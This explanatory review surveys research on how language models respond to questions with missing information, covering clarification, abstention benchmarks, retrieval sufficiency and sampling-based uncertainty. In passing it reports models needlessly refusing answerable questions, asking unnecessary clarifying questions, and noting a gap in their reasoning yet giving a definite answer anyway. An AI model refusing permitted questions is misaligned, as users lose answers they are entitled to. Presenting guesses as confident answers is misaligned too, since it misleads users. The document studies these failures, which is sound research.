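Answers to the shortened questions were marked wrong if they did not match the key for the original question. "Sioux" counts as an error even if the model took "this chief" to be Sitting Bull and recalled his tribe correctly. Of the attempted answers to incomplete prompts, 48% matched the key. Popular default answers may account for some of these, but many of the shortened questions probably still contained enough information to identify the right answer. The average therefore includes both questions that a well-informed reader could answer and questions that nobody could, and removing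 all identifying information may have a larger effect.

The clarification rate depends almost entirely on a correction to the labels. The two raters originally labelled most requests for clarification as wrong answers. Before the analysis, the team reviewed 468 replies with the help of an AI system and relabelled 247 as abstentions, including 238 replies to incomplete prompts. The only other abstention on an incomplete prompt was a response that hit the length limit without producing text. Under the original labels, the clarification rate would have been close to zero, and the error rate on incomplete prompts would have been as high as 68%. The correction follows the study's scoring rules, and a request for missing information is clearly not a wrong answer.

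Fourteen questions referred to answer options that the models never saw, so even the full versions were unanswerable. With those questions excluded, selective risk rose from 34.1% to 48.8%, a slightly larger increase than in the full data. The study's main registered comparison was between complete general questions (28.9% wrong) and incomplete specialist ones (67.2% wrong). This comparison is less useful because the topic changes as well as the wording. Many of the specialist questions also come from TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions.

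### Recognising ambiguity without asking about it

A model might not ask for clarification because it fails to detect that information is missing, or it might detect the gap and answer anyway. To distinguish these possibilities, Su and Cardie gave ten models 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, a dataset based on web searches. Human annotators had labelled 575 of these questions ambiguous. The models answered each question normally and, in a separate test, judged whether it was ambiguous.

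In the separate test, nine of the ten models flagged 55% to 80% of the ambiguous questions. When answering normally, all ten asked for clarification on 0.2% to 4.9% of these questions. The table shows six of the models.

| Model | Ambiguous questions flagged | Clear questions wrongly flagged | Ambiguous questions that led to a clarifying question |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 0.3% |
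| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 5.9% | 0.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 2.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 4.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7% | 68.2% | 1.9% |

The false alarms weaken the claim that models recognize ambiguous questions but don't show it. Qwen2.5-14B flagged clear questions almost as often as ambiguous ones, so its judgments are weak evidence that it recognizes ambiguity. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet distinguished the two, though not well. Claude 3.5 Haiku asked for clarification most often, but it did so slightly more often for clear questions (5.4%) than for ambiguous ones.

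AmbigQA also defines ambiguity broadly. Its annotators listed every plausible answer they could find in Wikipedia, which is partly why Huang and colleagues decided against using most of the dataset. Many of its questions may have one reading that most users would intend, in which case a direct answer is reasonable. This may help explain why these models asked so much less often than those in Sadi and colleagues' experiment. The phrase "this chief" is visibly incomplete, whereas "When does MasterChef Junior start in 2018?" looks complete until one learns that the date differs between countries. These models are also older, which may be another reason they asked less often.

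The reasoning models write before a reply gives clearer evidence that they can detect a gap and still answer. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, tested models on questions with a missing premise. The models abstained on only 18.6% to 41.4% of them, although they solved most of the complete questions. In some cases, a model identified the missing premise in its reasoning, then assumed a value for it and gave a definite answer. Even after the researchers trained one Qwen3 model on such questions, it identified the gap in its reasoning in 77.8% of cases but abstained in only 63.6%.

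### AbstentionBench and reasoning training

AbstentionBench covers a wider range of gaps. Kirichenko and colleagues combined 20 datasets containing over 35,000 questions that a model should not answer directly, and tested 20 models. They distinguish underspecified context, where the background lacks a necessary detail, from underspecified intent, where the user's request is unclear. Their main measure is recall, the share of these questions on which a model abstains. Asking for clarification or giving an answer for each possible meaning counts as abstention.

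No model did consistently well. Recall was close to zero on medical questions from which the researchers had removed all the patient's details. Increasing the size of Llama 3.1 from 8 to 405 billion parameters barely changed average recall. *Abstain-R1* (2026) also finds no steady improvement with model size on unanswerable questions.

Training models to reason made them worse at abstaining. Kirichenko and colleagues found that two reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than the instruction-tuned models they were built from. They abstained less even on mathematics, where reasoning training improves accuracy most, and they often invented the missing context. When the researchers let one of them reason for longer, it solved more of the complete problems but did not abstain more often, and on one dataset it abstained less.

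A plausible cause is that reasoning training rewards correct final answers and uses problems that have one. Tülu 3, a family of models whose developers released a version from each stage of training, provides some support. The models abstained less often after the stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers. But when the context was underspecified, abstention had already dropped sharply in an earlier stage, when the models learned from example responses. Reasoning training is therefore only part of the explanation.

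The scores have some measurement error. A small Llama model judged whether each response was an abstention, and it agreed with human labels 88% of the time. Its instructions included whether the question called for abstention, which could have influenced its decisions. Several of the mathematics questions also keep only their final sentence, so they omit more than most users would.

In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in newer open models from six families. They warned the models that information might be missing and told them to abstain if it was. The reasoning versions still abstained less reliably than they solved complete questions, while the reverse was true of four of the six instruction-tuned versions. The models needed at most about a quarter of their reasoning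 to identify the gap, but they kept reasoning afterwards.

All the reasoning models also did worse than a group of 83 people. The comparison favours the people because they first had to choose between "answerable" and "not definitively answerable". Their task was closer to Su and Cardie's ambiguity test than to answering a question normally.

### Results for newer commercial models

Commercial models released since then vary widely. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) tested models on unanswerable questions about images and text. Under ordinary instructions, GPT-5 abstained on 4.9% of one set and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 1.2%. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) gave models office tasks with missing details and a tool for asking the user. Over 100 sessions each, GPT-5.2 asked at least once in 52%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. The first two asked, on average, about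 halfway through the task.

A model can abstain often without being good at detecting gaps. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) tested eight recent models on multiple-choice questions about Arctic science that included an option to abstain, then replaced the right answer with a wrong one. When the right answer was present, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol abstained on 0.2% of questions, the Claude models on 36.1% to 48.5%, and OpenAI's Astra on 63.0%. Removing the right answer raised these rates by only 1.5 to 11.1 percentage points, and the increase was statistically reliable only for Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Most of the variation between models therefore reflects how cautious they are in general. None of these tests removed the name of a person or thing from a factual question, so they do not show how the newest models would respond to "this chief" when the prompt does not identify the chief.

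### What 369,837 queries can and cannot show

In *What Makes a Good Query?*, Watson, Cho and colleagues (2026) looked for a link between wording and errors on a much larger scale. Their 369,837 queries, which they describe as real-world, come from 13 public test sets, including exam questions, rather than from records of conversations with users. A language model labelled each query for 17 features, such as lack of specificity. GPT-4o then answered six rewordings of each query. A query counted as "safe" if all six answers were acceptable, "borderline" if one to three were wrong, and "risky" if four or more were wrong.

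Lack of specificity was the feature most strongly associated with more errors, with an odds ratio of 2.38. For example, if 30% of specific queries were risky, this ratio would imply that about 50% of unspecific ones were. Words such as "this" and "he", which refer to something mentioned elsewhere, had an odds ratio of only 1.24. Queries labelled as answerable were much less likely to produce errors (odds ratio 0.33), the strongest association in either direction.

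Watson and colleagues warn against reading these associations as causes. Vague questions may concern harder facts, and Su and Cardie's results suggest that this happens. GPT-4.1 answered 68.7% of their clear questions correctly, but only 55.0% of the rewritten questions that each specified one meaning of an ambiguous question, so these questions were harder even with precise wording. The odds ratio of 2.38 is not adjusted for differences between test sets, although the direction of the effect held when the researchers did adjust for them. The data also cover only one model and do not measure how often it asked for clarification.

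Huang and colleagues changed the wording of the questions, which gives better evidence of a causal effect. They had one model rewrite underspecified questions and another answer the rewritten versions. On HotpotQA, GPT-4o's score, which measures word overlap with the correct answer, rose from 34.6% to 51.8%. However, the rewriting model could see the answer key, so it could add hints as well as missing details. The researchers found that the rewritten questions shared few words with the answers, but a hint doesn't have to repeat a word from the answer. They present the gain as an upper bound.

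### When guessing is reasonable

A likely reading is often what the user meant. Someone who asks when a television series starts usually wants the date in their own country. Kirichenko and colleagues excluded from AbstentionBench one set of questions that don't state a time, because such questions typically have several acceptable answers. Su and Cardie cite a finding that more than half the questions in a large collection of web searches are ambiguous, so an assistant that asked about every ambiguity would interrupt its users constantly. Tsvilodub and colleagues argue that models should abstain only in critical cases.

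A simple calculation shows when a guess is worthwhile. Suppose a right answer is worth 1 point and a wrong one costs w points. A clarifying question leads to the right answer but costs the user c points in time and effort. If q is the chance that the model has misread the user, and it would otherwise answer correctly, guessing is better when

(1 − q) − qw > 1 − c, or equivalently q < c / (1 + w)

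With c = 0.1 and a harmless mistake (w = 0), a guess is worthwhile if the chance of a misreading is below 10%. If a mistake loses 9 points (w = 9), that limit falls to 1%. A question about the date of a television programme is closer to the first case, and one about the dose for a dog of unknown weight is much closer to the second. These limits differ from the grading thresholds that Kalai and colleagues propose because they include the benefit of asking a question that the user can answer.

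The model can also answer and state its assumption, as in "Apache, if you mean Geronimo". This adds very little for the user to read and makes a misreading easy to correct. Studies classify such replies differently. Sadi and colleagues count any reply that offers an answer as an attempt, while AbstentionBench can count a reply with enough caveats as an abstention. In Sadi and colleagues' experiment, 94% of attempted answers stated no assumption. Guessing is much harder to justify in those cases, except where the shortened question still had only one sensible answer.

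## Asking for, inferring or retrieving what is missing

If a prompt mentions "this chief" without identifying him, a system can ask the user for his name, look for it in earlier messages or attached images, or search for it in documents. Contrastive decoding and written reasoning can improve recall from the model's weights, but they add no information about whom the user meant. The system also has to detect that something is missing, and one common signal is disagreement between several answers sampled from the same model.

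### Asking only when the answer depends on it

A system can decide whether to ask by answering the question under several possible readings and comparing the answers. Suppose a model puts the chance that the user means Geronimo at 50%, Cochise at 20% and Sitting Bull at 30%. If the question is which continent the chief lived on, all three readings give the same answer, so there is no reason to ask. If the question is about his tribe, two readings give Apache and one gives Sioux, so "Apache" has a 30% chance of being wrong. The earlier calculation assumed that mistakes are harmless and that a clarifying question takes away a tenth of the value of a right answer. Under those assumptions, asking is worthwhile when the chance of a wrong answer is above 10%, as it is here.

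Entropy separates this kind of uncertainty from ignorance of the fact:

H(answer) = I(answer; referent) + H(answer | referent)

The last term is the average uncertainty that remains once the model knows whom the user means. The middle term, called mutual information, is the uncertainty a clarifying question can remove. In the example, the total uncertainty is about 0.61 with natural logarithms, and asking removes all of it if the model knows each chief's tribe. If the model knows none of their tribes, most of the uncertainty is in the last term, and a search would help more than a question.

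IntentSim (Zhang and Choi, 2025) estimates uncertainty to decide when to ask for clarification. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that clarifying 10% of ambiguous cases this way doubled the gain in performance, presumably compared with choosing cases at random. Any method that compares readings depends on the model generating the right ones, and it has nothing to compare if the model generates only Geronimo.

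Assistants rarely ask clarifying questions unless told to, which Su and Cardie attribute to training that rewards replies human raters find helpful. Developers can train a model on examples of good clarifying questions, which researchers have collected from crowdworkers and Stack Exchange. They can also let the model choose whether to answer or ask, then reward the result. AmbigQA would suit this second approach because it provides several specific versions of each ambiguous question, with their answers, which a simulated user could use to reply to the model's questions.

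Such data are scarcer for agents, which are models that carry out many steps with software tools. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* that the training examples would have to include a long research process and suitable questions to the user along the way.

### What asking restores in long tasks

LHAW starts from complete tasks in three existing agent benchmarks. A language model splits each instruction into pieces of information, then scores each piece from 0 to 1 on how critical it is and on how easily an agent could guess it. A piece's priority is the first score multiplied by one minus the second. The researchers then delete one or two pieces and run agents on the shortened task. They call a deletion outcome-critical if the agents always fail, divergent if the results vary, and benign if the agents reliably succeed. The final set has 285 shortened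 tasks.

In a second condition, the agents can question a simulated user, a language model that has the original instruction and answers only questions about the deleted pieces. The table gives results for 100 tasks from MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of tool use. The first three numeric columns show the percentage of tasks in which at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| Model | Complete task | Shortened, no questions | Shortened, questions allowed | Attempts with a question |
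|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100 | 47 | 78 | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100 | 46 | 72 | 63% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100 | 42 | 74 | 97% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87 | 39 | 71 | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93 | 44 | 65 | 50% |

The gains from asking, 21 to 32 percentage points, are more informative than the initial drop. Half of these tasks were chosen because agents had always failed them without the missing information, so the drop would be smaller for an ordinary sample of incomplete instructions. The remaining gap to 100% is probably exaggerated too, because Pu and colleagues chose tasks that Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 had all passed at least once in three attempts, and some of those passes would not recur. The paper gives Gemini 3 Pro's gain as 26 points in one place and 31 in another, and the table uses the lower figure.

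GPT-5.2 asked questions in nearly every attempt but gained no more than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which asked less often. Among attempts that included a question, a language model acting as judge found unnecessary questions in 38% of GPT-5.2's and too few questions in 31% of Gemini 3 Flash's. The most common fault overall was combining several questions in one.

How often a model asks also depends on the task. On the software repair tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11% of attempts and gained nothing, while Gemini 3 Flash never asked. GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of attempts, and its success rate rose from 69% to 91%, slightly above the 88% it achieved on the complete tasks.

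Instructions can change how often a model asks for missing information. When the prompt told Sonnet 4.5 that the user was waiting to answer and that it should not guess, it asked 266 questions on MCP-Atlas, and its score for partial progress rose by 25.6 points. When the prompt described the user as very busy, it asked fewer than half as many questions (124), and its score rose by about two thirds as much (16.7 points).

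Pu and colleagues also tried replacing a detail with a vague phrase such as "the file" instead of deleting it. This could be harder for agents, which often made confident but wrong assumptions, whereas deleting the detail entirely sometimes made the gap easier to notice. "This chief" resembles the vague version, since the sentence is grammatical and appears to refer to someone. Asking may also be less effective in practice than in these tests, because the simulated user always has the missing detail, whereas a real user may have forgotten the chief's name.

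### Rewriting the question

A rewriter takes an incomplete question and any accompanying conversation or image, and produces a complete question for the model to answer. The experiment by Huang and colleagues shows how much this could help if the rewriter had access to what the user meant. The figures are percentage scores for word overlap with the correct answer, on questions that their classifier labelled underspecified.

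| Test set | GPT-4o, original | GPT-4o, rewritten | Gemini 2.5 Flash, original | Gemini 2.5 Flash, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 37.0 | 57.3 | 38.8 | 50.0 |
| HotpotQA | 34.6 | 51.8 | 41.2 | 50.6 |
| TriviaQA | 75.8 | 83.6 | 76.0 | 74.4 |
| FRAMES | 24.4 | 41.6 | 37.1 | 46.5 |

These gains are an upper limit, because the rewriter had access to the answer key. Even so, the classifier labelled between 14% and 36% of the rewritten questions as incomplete.

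When a question comes with an image, the image often shows what the question leaves out. Choi, Son and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Leave Unsaid*, collected 653 questions with images from Korean online communities. One user asked whether there were more dragons "besides those 3 baby dragons". The rewritten question names the game, Genshin Impact, and the character who assigns the quest. Across six models, rewriting the questions raised scores by 7.8 to 21.7 percentage points. GPT-5 went from 48.0% to 57.6% and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 48.5% to 56.7%. GPT-5 Nano, the smallest GPT-5 model, gained the most and GPT-5 Mini the least, so the benefit did not shrink steadily as models got larger.

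These gains include work that the rewriter did for the answering model. GPT-5.1 rewrote the questions with access to the image and web search, and recognising the game in a screenshot can be the hardest part of a question. Giving GPT-5 web search for the original questions added 7.6 points, two fewer than rewriting, and Choi and colleagues conclude that search cannot make up for what users leave out. This comparison is complicated by the rewriter's use of search to check names, which put some search results into the rewritten questions.

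Three annotators then reviewed every rewritten question and corrected details that GPT-5.1 had made up. Without such a check, a rewriter can make the original problem harder to detect. If it guesses a name and turns "Of which tribe was this chief?" into "Of which tribe was Geronimo a chief?", the answering model receives a complete question about a familiar person, with no sign that the name was a guess. A safer rewriter would copy names from the conversation or image and leave the question unchanged if it found none.

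### When documents contain the missing link

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) searches a collection of documents and puts the best-matching passages into the prompt. The search always returns passages, even if none contains the answer. For example, a page about Geronimo matches the words "tribe" and "chief" well, but it cannot show which person the user meant.

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a context as sufficient if it supports a plausible answer to the question. If a text says only that Ali lives in Paris, it is insufficient for naming his country, because there is also a Paris in Texas. It becomes sufficient if it adds that he took a train from Paris to Marseille. When a question is ambiguous, the context must resolve the ambiguity and answer the resulting question. But the paper also counts a context as sufficient for "What sport does Mia play?"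 if it describes two women called Mia, one who plays basketball and one who plays volleyball, because it answers the question for either. A model can give both answers from such a text, but has no basis for choosing between them.

The definition needs no answer key, so a model can apply it to new questions. Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 difficult examples. Joren and colleagues then used these judgments to study how models respond to retrieved text, and found that adding documents improved overall accuracy but made models abstain less. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abstention rate fell from 84.1% to 52%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 100% to 18.6%. These models often gave wrong answers when the context was insufficient, but they were right in 35% to 62% of such cases, partly because they recalled the missing fact from their weights.

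Abstaining whenever the context is insufficient would therefore discard many right answers. Joren and colleagues instead combined the judgment of whether the context was sufficient with the model's own confidence, and abstained when the two together predicted an error. This raised the share of given answers that were right by at most 2% to 10%, depending on the model. Training models to reply "I don't know" to some questions worked less well, because the models still gave wrong answers more often than they abstained.

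Newer work finds the same weakness in models of up to 32 billion parameters. Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026), in *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, told 12 open models to reply "unanswerable" if the documents lacked the answer. The models still answered 40.0% to 99.3% of the questions with insufficient documents. Qwen3-14B, one of the two best models on this measure, was also overcautious, refusing 27.0% of the questions whose documents did contain the answer.

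A typical gap is one missing fact in a chain of facts. To find the birth year of the director of *Parasite*, a model needs one passage that names Bong Joon-ho and another that gives his birth year. If the second passage is about the film's awards instead, both passages are relevant but the birth year is missing. Chen and colleagues built a small checker, RINSE, that runs before the model answers. It tests whether the passages cover every part of the question, whether any passage offers an answer, and whether a small language model rates the passages as sufficient when taken together. Given a sufficient and an insufficient version of the same case, RINSE scored the sufficient one higher 83.7% of the time, compared with 78.4% for a leading commercial model and 50% by chance. When the score is low, a system could search again or ask the user.

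Tests and training data for this ability can be too easy. On one dataset, counting how many of a question's words appeared in the passage separated answerable questions from unrelated ones 99.3% of the time. The same method worked only 57.3% of the time when people had written the unanswerable questions to fit the passage. *GRACE* (2026), which trains models to answer or abstain depending on the evidence, therefore removes the supporting passages from real search results instead of substituting random text.

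Documents can also stop a model from using facts it learned in training. In *MuninAI* (2026), a fixed set of retrieved abstracts lowered the scores of three models by 0.18 to 0.31 compared with no documents. The Qwen models often declined to answer when the abstracts lacked a requested value, although they might have recalled it. Insufficient documents can therefore lead to false answers or needless refusals, depending on the model and the instructions.

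In Su and Cardie's experiment, supplying Wikipedia passages raised average accuracy on ambiguous questions from 46% to 55%, but it made clarifying questions, which were already rare, even less frequent.

### Searching with an incomplete question

A vague question makes the search itself worse. Wen and colleagues tested three research agents, which search repeatedly and then write a long report. To find out what people omit, they compared the first and last versions of questions that three junior researchers had asked one agent. In 176 of 203 cases, the last version added information, most often a limit on time, place or population. The team then removed similar details from benchmark questions.

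The reports met the original requirements less well, but for the two agents that cite their sources, the citations supported the claims about as often as before. The agents' search terms came less often from the user's question and, in most cases, more often from outside both the question and the documents found so far. Wen and colleagues suggest that these outside terms come from associations learned in training. If so, a default referent can determine which documents the agent finds, and a report may be accurate and well sourced in every sentence but answer a question the user did not ask.

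The agents usually did not mention that anything was missing. When they did, they mostly stated an assumption and continued. In three of four conditions, reports that stated an assumption lost more quality than reports that did not. Agents may notice only the most serious gaps, so this does not show that stating assumptions is harmful.

### Gaps in a knowledge graph

A knowledge graph can also lack the link needed to answer a question. *What Breaks Knowledge Graph based RAG?* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) introduces BRINK, a benchmark that tests whether systems combining a graph with a language model can work around such gaps. The researchers first use an algorithm to find rules in the graph, for example that someone's parent's child is often their sibling. They then delete a fact that can be inferred using a rule, keep the facts needed to infer it, and ask about the deleted one. If the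 graph no longer lists Jaxon as Justin Bieber's brother, a system can still go from Justin to his father Jeremy and from Jeremy to Jaxon.

One study tested six systems on three graphs, with numbers in place of names so that the language models could not recall the answers from their weights. Performance mostly fell when the triple that directly stated the answer was missing. Among correctly answered questions, the share of responses that included the answer from the deleted triple fell in all six systems. Systems trained on the task lost less than those that relied on prompting alone. Some failures came from the search, which returned unrelated paths. In others, the right triple was present but the model did not use it. Asked for the actor Ian Holm's spouse, one system retrieved the triple naming Penelope Wilton but answered "Marriage", a word from other retrieved paths.

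Some missed answers are not failures of reasoning, because the benchmark accepts rules that hold in as few as 30% of the cases where their conditions apply. For example, the child of a person's parent could be that person's sister, or the person in the question. When the researchers restored the names, scores rose considerably, which suggests that the models filled gaps in the graph by associative recall. A model that does this can present a recalled guess as if it had found it in the graph.

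### Agreement between sampled answers

A model that is unsure of a fact will often give different answers when it samples several times. Counting different wordings would exaggerate this, since "Apache" and "He was an Apache chief" mean the same thing. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, therefore proposed semantic entropy, which measures variation in meaning. A second model groups two answers together if each implies the other. The entropy is then

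SE = −Σ p(c) log p(c)

where p(c) is the combined probability of the answers in group c, or in simpler versions their share of the samples. If five of ten answers amount to Apache, three to Sioux and two to Cherokee, the semantic entropy is about 1.03. If all ten amount to Apache, it is zero.

A low value shows that the model consistently gives one answer, but the answer can still be wrong. *Semantic Energy* (2025) gives the example of a model that repeats the same wrong answer five times and so has an entropy of zero. An incomplete question can easily produce this result. The probability of an answer is a sum over possible referents r:

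p(answer | prompt) = Σ p(r | prompt) · p(answer | prompt, r)

Suppose a model takes "this chief" to mean Geronimo with 97% probability and Sitting Bull with 3%, and correctly recalls each chief's tribe. The entropy is only 0.13 nats, and there is an 86% chance that five samples will all answer Apache. If only 30% of users mean an Apache chief, as in the earlier example, most users get a wrong answer without any warning. The samples reflect the model's distribution over possible referents, which can differ greatly from what users mean.

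*Why Don't You Know?* (2026) finds this pattern in practice, with lower uncertainty scores for ambiguous questions than for questions that models answered incorrectly. Asking models to state their confidence in words detected ambiguity better in some cases. High entropy is also hard to interpret because it can mean that the model lacks the fact, the referent is unclear or the question has several right answers. To separate the first two causes, a system can insert each plausible name into the question and sample again. If the answers agree for each name but differ between names, the missing information is whom the user means.

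### One question, four remedies

Suppose a user asks "Of which tribe was this chief?", meaning Sitting Bull, but the model strongly associates the question with Geronimo. The likely result depends on whether an earlier message names Sitting Bull and whether the system uses that message.

| Remedy | No name in the conversation | Sitting Bull named earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Clarifying question | The user supplies the name, and the model answers "Sioux" | An unnecessary interruption |
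| Rewriting | The rewriter inserts Geronimo, and the model answers "Apache" | The rewriter copies the right name, and the model answers "Sioux" |
| Retrieval | The search returns pages about several chiefs, none of which identifies the right one | A search for Sitting Bull returns a page that gives his tribe |
| Sampling | Nearly every answer is "Apache" | Nearly every answer is "Sioux" |

A system should therefore look for the name in the conversation first and ask the user only if it isn't there. If the user can't remember the name but can describe the chief, a search may identify him. Sampling does little to show which case applies, because the entropy is close to zero in both.
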